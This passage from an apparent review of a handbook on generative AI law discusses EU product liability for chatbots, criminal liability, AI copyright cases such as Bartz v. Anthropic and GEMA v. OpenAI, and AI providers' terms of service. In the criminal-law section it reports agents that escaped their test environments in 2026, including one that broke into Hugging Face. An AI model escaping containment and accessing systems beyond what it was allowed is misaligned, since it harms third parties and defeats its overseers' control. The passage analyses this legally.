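The revised directive applies only to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A European family suing over a death in April 2025 would have had to rely on the 1985 directive, which did not mention software, or on national fault rules. The revised directive could apply if the same events happened in Spain with a version of ChatGPT released in 2027.

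Judging by the text of the revised directive, the family could easily show that ChatGPT was a product. The directive covers software, including AI systems, whether customers install it or use it online. In California, whether ChatGPT is a product is still an open question. OpenAI would count as the manufacturer because it develops both the model and the chatbot. Liability is less clear if another company builds a companion app on OpenAI's model. Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell suggests that the model's provider could then be liable as the maker of a defective component, or that the app's developer could become a manufacturer by substantially modifying the model.

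OpenAI could still argue that a chatbot's reply is information and therefore not a product. The directive's recitals exclude information from the definition of a product, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The family would answer that their complaint concerned the software that produced the reply. The dispute would be much the same as in Garcia, except that the First Amendment would not be at issue.

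The chatbot's generality would be less of a problem in this case than Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell's argument implies. A chatbot may have many uses, but a distressed teenager confiding in it is among the easiest to foresee. The objection is more convincing for rare tasks that no developer would think to test. The proposed test based on monitoring would help the family's case even more, since their central allegation would be that OpenAI saw the warning signs and failed to act.

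The largest advantage over US law concerns proof. Once the family had presented a plausible claim, a court could order OpenAI to disclose relevant evidence, and would presume a defect if the company refused. If the family established a defect, the court would presume that it caused the death, provided the harm was of a kind typically consistent with that defect. A suicide after the safeguards against suicide failed would arguably qualify. OpenAI could try to rebut the presumption with evidence of earlier suicidal thoughts, but the burden would fall on the company. Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell worries that easing proof may not work for general-purpose models because the rules refer to high-risk systems. That criticism is right about the withdrawn draft, but the revised directive's rules on proof do not use the AI Act's risk categories, so they should cover ChatGPT.

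The withdrawal leaves a gap for other victims. Under the revised directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover businesses that lose money, people defamed by a chatbot, or job applicants rejected by biased software. They must rely on other laws, often national rules that require proof of fault, without the help with evidence that the draft would have given them. The draft's protection would have been limited, though. It would not have made anyone strictly liable, and Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell shows that it might not have covered general-purpose models, because it used the AI Act's definition of an "AI system", which is separate from the Act's definition of a general-purpose model.

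### Criminal law and agents that break into computers

Panattoni's chapter on criminal law raises the question of who can be guilty when a generative system does harm that nobody intended. Someone who deliberately uses a chatbot to commit a crime is guilty just as if they had used any other tool. If there is no such person, only offences based on carelessness remain. In one of the coordinated cases against OpenAI, the family of Zane Shamblin cites California's manslaughter statute as well as the ban on encouraging suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. Involuntary manslaughter requires no intent to kill, but it does require far worse carelessness than an ordinary negligence claim. A prosecutor would also have to decide whose carelessness it was, which is difficult when hundreds of people have shaped a model.

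The same question arises for the AI agents that escaped their environments and entered outside systems in the summer of 2026. The handbook predates these incidents, so this analysis goes beyond Panattoni's chapter. US federal law and the EU's directive on attacks against information systems both punish intentional access without authorisation. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face cannot stand trial, and if no employee intended the break-in, the usual hacking offence does not apply to anyone. Employees who repeated the test without better safeguards after learning that an agent had escaped would have a weaker defence, but many legal systems would call that recklessness, which is not always enough for a hacking conviction.

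Civil law also has difficulty with such incidents. Ramakrishnan lists the internal use of models among the limits of product liability, because a company testing its own agent has sold the victim nothing. In the EU, only individuals can claim under the revised directive, so a company such as Hugging Face would need to prove fault under national law. Ramakrishnan's version of negligence would work better. Breaking into a computer closely resembles a crime, so the victim could reach a jury without separate proof of carelessness, and the wider duty of care would cover the victim's financial losses. No court has yet adopted this approach for AI agents, but one may soon have to consider a related claim. The October lawsuits cite OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face, and Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa's includes a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

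## Copyright and the terms that AI providers set

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on a novel without asking the novelist, and a customer then has the chatbot write a sequel. This raises three separate copyright questions: whether the company infringed by copying the novel for training, whether the sequel infringes because it is too close to the novel, and whether anyone owns the sequel. A court could find the training lawful and the sequel infringing, or find that neither infringes and that nobody owns the sequel.

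Two chapters of the handbook cover these questions. In *Generative AI and IP Under US Law* (2025), Bruce Boyden surveys copyright, patents, trademarks, trade secrets and publicity rights in the United States. For each, Boyden considers whether the law protects AI-generated material and whether AI providers are liable for using existing material. In *Copyright and Generative AI in Japan and China* (2025), Christoph Rademacher and Wanru Cai examine how the two countries balance copyright owners' interests against a national policy of promoting AI, concentrating on training data and the ownership of output. Boyden's focus on "near-term developments and controversies" is useful to practitioners but dates quickly. The most important US rulings on training came after the contributors had finished writing.

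### Fair use and Bartz v. Anthropic

The United States has no statute on AI training. AI companies rely on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without the owner's permission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026), courts consider four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", as a parody is
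- the nature of the copied work
- how much of the work the defendant copied
- the effect on the market for the work, which the Supreme Court has called the most important factor

The first major copyright test for a chatbot was *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022. It later bought millions of print books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept both kinds of copy in a permanent "central library", from which engineers chose books for training.

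Judge William Alsup assessed the training and the library separately. For training, Anthropic copied each chosen book into a working set, cleaned up the text and converted it into tokens. Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that the finished models contained compressed copies of the books, but still found the training "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair. He found that copying entire books was reasonably necessary. Only the second fair use factor counted against Anthropic, because the company had valued the books for their expressive qualities.

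A company whose chatbot reproduces novels on request could not rely on this part of the ruling as easily as Anthropic. The authors who sued did not allege that Claude had ever given users an infringing copy of their books, and Anthropic had put filtering software between the model and the public.

Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, since each scan replaced a print copy that Anthropic owned, but keeping the pirated books was not. In a passage quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), Alsup called piracy of otherwise available books "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if a company uses them for training and deletes them immediately. But he did not decide the case on that basis. Anthropic had kept pirated books after deciding never to train on them again, so training could not justify the whole library.

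### The $1.5 billion settlement

Anthropic agreed to settle in August 2025, before a trial over the pirated books. The court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,100 per work before lawyers' fees and costs.

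Statutory damages for copyright infringement help explain why Anthropic would pay so much after winning on training. The usual minimum of $750 per work would have come to about $362 million, and the maximum for wilful infringement, $150,000 per work, to about $72 billion. The authors also had reasons to settle, because they could have lost at trial and Anthropic was already challenging their right to sue as a class.

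The settlement covers far fewer works than the seven million copies that Anthropic downloaded, partly because a book qualified only if it was registered with the US Copyright Office in time. The court overruled objections from authors who had not registered their books.

The settlement does not license Anthropic to use the books in future. Authors gave up claims over past copying for training and for the library, but kept any claims about Claude's output and about Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. The settlement also does not set a price for training. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company could lawfully buy the same books, scan them and train on them, and buying them would cost less than $10 million at an assumed $20 a copy.

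The remaining appeals concern only lawyers' fees. Mealey's *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026) reports two of them, over an award of more than $100 million to the authors' lawyers. The appeals should not delay payments to authors, because the settlement makes an exception for appeals limited to fees, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Publishers' Coordination Counsel files notice of appeal of fee award* (2026). Pawlak's *Bartz v Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying in instalments until September 2027, so authors will receive about 70% of the money in a first stage, no earlier than the end of 2026, and the rest later.

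### Courts that reasoned differently

In the same month as the Bartz ruling, another judge in the same district, Vince Chhabria, decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms*. Meta had trained its Llama models on books from pirate sites, and Chhabria found this was fair use. As the Congressional Research Service explains, he did not assess the downloads separately. Meta had downloaded the books to train Llama, so the transformative purpose of the training covered the downloads too.

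Although Meta won, Chhabria's reasoning is more dangerous for AI companies in the long run. He thought AI-generated books could harm the market for human-written ones even if they copied nothing from them, for example by flooding it with competing books on the same topics. He suggested that this theory, called market dilution, could be decisive in other cases, but the authors suing Meta had not produced the evidence to support it. Alsup had rejected the same argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would create competition for authors. Chhabria replied that no schoolchild can produce nearly as many competing books as AI can. That is a good answer on the facts, but it does not settle whether copyright should protect authors from competitors who do not copy them. The Copyright Office agrees with Chhabria that dilution can count, while some scholars reject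 the idea.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. ROSS had trained its legal research tool on headnotes, the short case summaries in the legal database Westlaw. The court held that copyright protects the headnotes and that ROSS's copying was not fair use. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026), the two companies had been rivals, which makes harm to the market easier to see than in Bartz. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the ruling on the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea.

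The decision may not help authors much against chatbots, because the court stressed that ROSS's tool did not generate new text. Lawyers still expect its reasoning to be tested in pending generative AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The Congressional Research Service cites a count of more than 150 lawsuits by copyright owners against AI companies. It also reports that the US Department of Justice filed a brief in September supporting OpenAI's defence in one of them. By early December 2026, no federal appeals court appeared to have decided whether training a generative model is fair use.

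The Munich Regional Court took a stricter view in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, decided on 11 November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, showed that simple prompts could make ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The court held that the lyrics memorised in the model's parameters were legally copies. EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the owner opts out, but the court ruled that this exception did not cover lasting copies inside a model. It also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers and rejected the company's argument that users were to blame.

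Alsup had assumed much the same about memorisation in Claude and still ruled for Anthropic on training. One reason for the difference is that American judges can weigh a new purpose against the copying under fair use, whereas European courts have to find a specific exception that applies. European courts also disagree about the models themselves. A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image generator was not an "infringing copy", because it did not store the pictures used to train it. The Munich and London rulings were both first-instance decisions, open to appeal.

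### Japan's exception for data analysis

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act allows the use of protected works for data analysis, including AI training. *AI Boom or Copyright Doom*, from the US think tank CEPA, notes that AI companies owe nothing for such use. The legislature made the change partly because industry expected new products to come from analysing large amounts of information.

Japan's exception does not apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner". The dispute there is about when training does too much harm, which is close to the fourth fair use factor. The government's copyright agency has published guidance on this question. Ueno, who served on the subcommittee that helped to draft it, accepts in *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan* (2024) that it will need revision as the technology changes. Major newspapers announced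 lawsuits against a US generative AI company in August 2025 (Tosaki, Tajima and Komiya, *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, 2026). A non-binding code on protecting intellectual property and on transparency followed a year later (Chambers, *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, 2026). Japan is still friendlier to AI developers than most countries, but its exception has not ended the dispute over training. China has no equivalent exception.

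### Infringing output and ownership

In the United States, an output infringes if the model actually copied the work and the output is "substantially similar" to it. Copying may be fairly easy to prove if the work was in the training data, but whether an output is substantially similar is harder to predict. Copyright does not protect an artist's general style, but it can protect a fictional character, which is why Disney and Universal are suing the image service Midjourney over pictures of characters from *Star Wars* and *Frozen*.

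Copyright infringement is a form of strict liability, so the user's intentions may make no difference. Someone who has never seen the original can still infringe it. Providers can also be liable. According to Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (2025), a provider in Japan is more likely to be liable if its service produces infringing output very often, or if it knows of a strong risk and takes no precautions.

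The clearest US rule on ownership is that a work needs a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture that Stephen Thaler said an AI program had made by itself. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Most users, however, direct the program with prompts. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Copyright Office's view is that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give a person enough control to be the author. The office compares the user to a client who gives an artist general directions. Critics compare the program to a camera, because the Supreme Court held in 1884 that copyright can protect photographs if the photographer makes creative choices such as composition and lighting. A court could choose between these views in a pending case, *Allen v. Perlmutter*.

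In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court recognised a user's copyright in an AI-generated image in *Li v. Liu*, which Conventus Law describes as the first of three notable Chinese cases on the subject. Li had made the image with Stable Diffusion, using text prompts, and the defendant had published it without permission. The court reasoned that choosing and refining the prompts and settings reflected Li's own creative judgement. Because the ruling depended on that work, it does not protect every AI-generated image. The US Copyright Office would probably have refused to register the same picture.

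### What Edwards and colleagues found in the terms

AI companies allocated ownership and risk in their own contracts before the courts had settled these questions, a practice lawyers call private ordering. In chapter 13, *Private Ordering and Generative AI* (2025), Lilian Edwards and colleagues report an early study of such contracts, based on documents from January to March 2023. The companion article describes 13 services from several countries, of which six produced text, four images and three audio or video. According to the chapter's abstract, the study also covered some companies building on others' models, but according to the article, the team left those companies for later.

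Nearly every service gave users ownership of the output. The possible exception was Baidu's Ernie Bot, whose terms claimed rights in "content", although this probably referred to Baidu's own infrastructure. Ownership often came with a condition. The image app Lensa, for example, required users to grant it a perpetual, worldwide licence to use and adapt what they made.

All 13 services put the risk of infringement on the user. Midjourney warned that if a user's knowing infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find you and collect that money from you". ChatGPT's terms required users to indemnify OpenAI (cover its losses) if a third party brought a claim over their use of the service. No provider acknowledged that it might be liable for training on protected works.

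Edwards and colleagues call this pattern a "platformisation paradigm". Providers present themselves as neutral intermediaries, like search engines or social networks, even though their own models generate the content. Most of the services had procedures for removing infringing material, and several threatened to ban repeat offenders. Platforms take these steps to qualify for protection from liability for what their users post. But that protection exists because a platform stores other people's content, while a chatbot's user supplies only the prompt.

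The removal procedures are better evidence for this interpretation than the ownership clauses, because companies that aren't platforms also leave ownership with their customers. A company that sells word-processing software, for example, doesn't claim the novels its customers write. The companion article also accepts a simpler explanation, that companies disclaim everything they can and wait for someone to sue.

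The companion article proposes extending the EU's Digital Services Act to foundation models. The Act requires platforms to publish clear rules and to enforce them with regard for users' fundamental rights. These duties would suit chatbots well, but the Act also contains a liability exemption that, according to the article, AI providers do not deserve. Legislators would have to extend the duties without the exemption.

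The study is a small pilot, and the team describes its results as qualitative. Terms were changing while the team collected them, and the researchers had little access to contracts between businesses. When they checked privacy policies again in late 2023, 12 of the 13 services had updated theirs, after Italy's data protection authority had taken action against ChatGPT that spring.

### Newer terms and promises to cover claims

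A much larger US study, *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026), examined the terms of 86 products and provides a check on these results. Newman and Sawicki published the draft in August 2026 but collected the terms between January and May 2025. Their study therefore describes the market about two years after the one Edwards and colleagues studied, and some of the terms will have changed since.

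| | 13 services, early 2023 | 86 products, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| User owns the output | All, with one possible exception | 57 (66%), plus 4 where it depends on the subscription |
| Terms put infringement risk on the user | All | 75 (87%) require the user to indemnify the provider |

The drop in ownership is smaller than it looks, because 21 of the 86 sets of terms don't address users' rights in output. Of the 65 that do, 57 (88%) give users outright ownership. These clauses may also give users less than they think, because a contract can transfer only the rights the provider has and can't create a copyright in a picture that the law treats as having no author.

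The finding about risk is well supported. Besides the 75 indemnity clauses, the terms of 36 products require users to promise that their use of the service will not infringe anyone's rights. Newman and Sawicki point out that users can hardly keep such a promise, because the output is partly random and they cannot know what it might resemble. They compare users to the crumple zones of a car, because users absorb the damage when AI companies and the content industries collide.

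An indemnity clause cannot stop a copyright owner from suing the provider, because the owner never agreed to it. If a court finds the provider liable, as the Munich court did in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the provider can use the clause to try to recover what it has to pay from the user. Consumer law in many countries might invalidate that claim, but the user would need money to fight it.

Newman and Sawicki found only two products whose terms promise to indemnify users for infringing output, Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot. Later promises by the largest providers seem to contradict this finding. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers of its Copilot products against copyright claims over output, if they used its built-in filters. OpenAI announced a similar "Copyright Shield" that November for ChatGPT Enterprise and for developers who build on its models.

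The difference depends mostly on who the customer is. Newman and Sawicki studied publicly available terms and excluded several business services that rely on private contracts, as well as cloud products such as Microsoft Azure AI and Google Cloud AI. Their sample therefore misses many of the contracts most likely to include a promise of protection, but their result still holds for the ordinary users they were interested in. A large company can get its AI provider to cover a copyright claim, while someone using the consumer version will usually have agreed to cover the provider. Edwards and colleagues were right about consumers, but their finding no longer applies to the whole market because of the later promises.

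Newman and Sawicki propose that legislators void the most one-sided clauses and, in some circumstances, penalise companies for using them. Penalties matter because an invalid clause can still discourage a user who does not know it is invalid.
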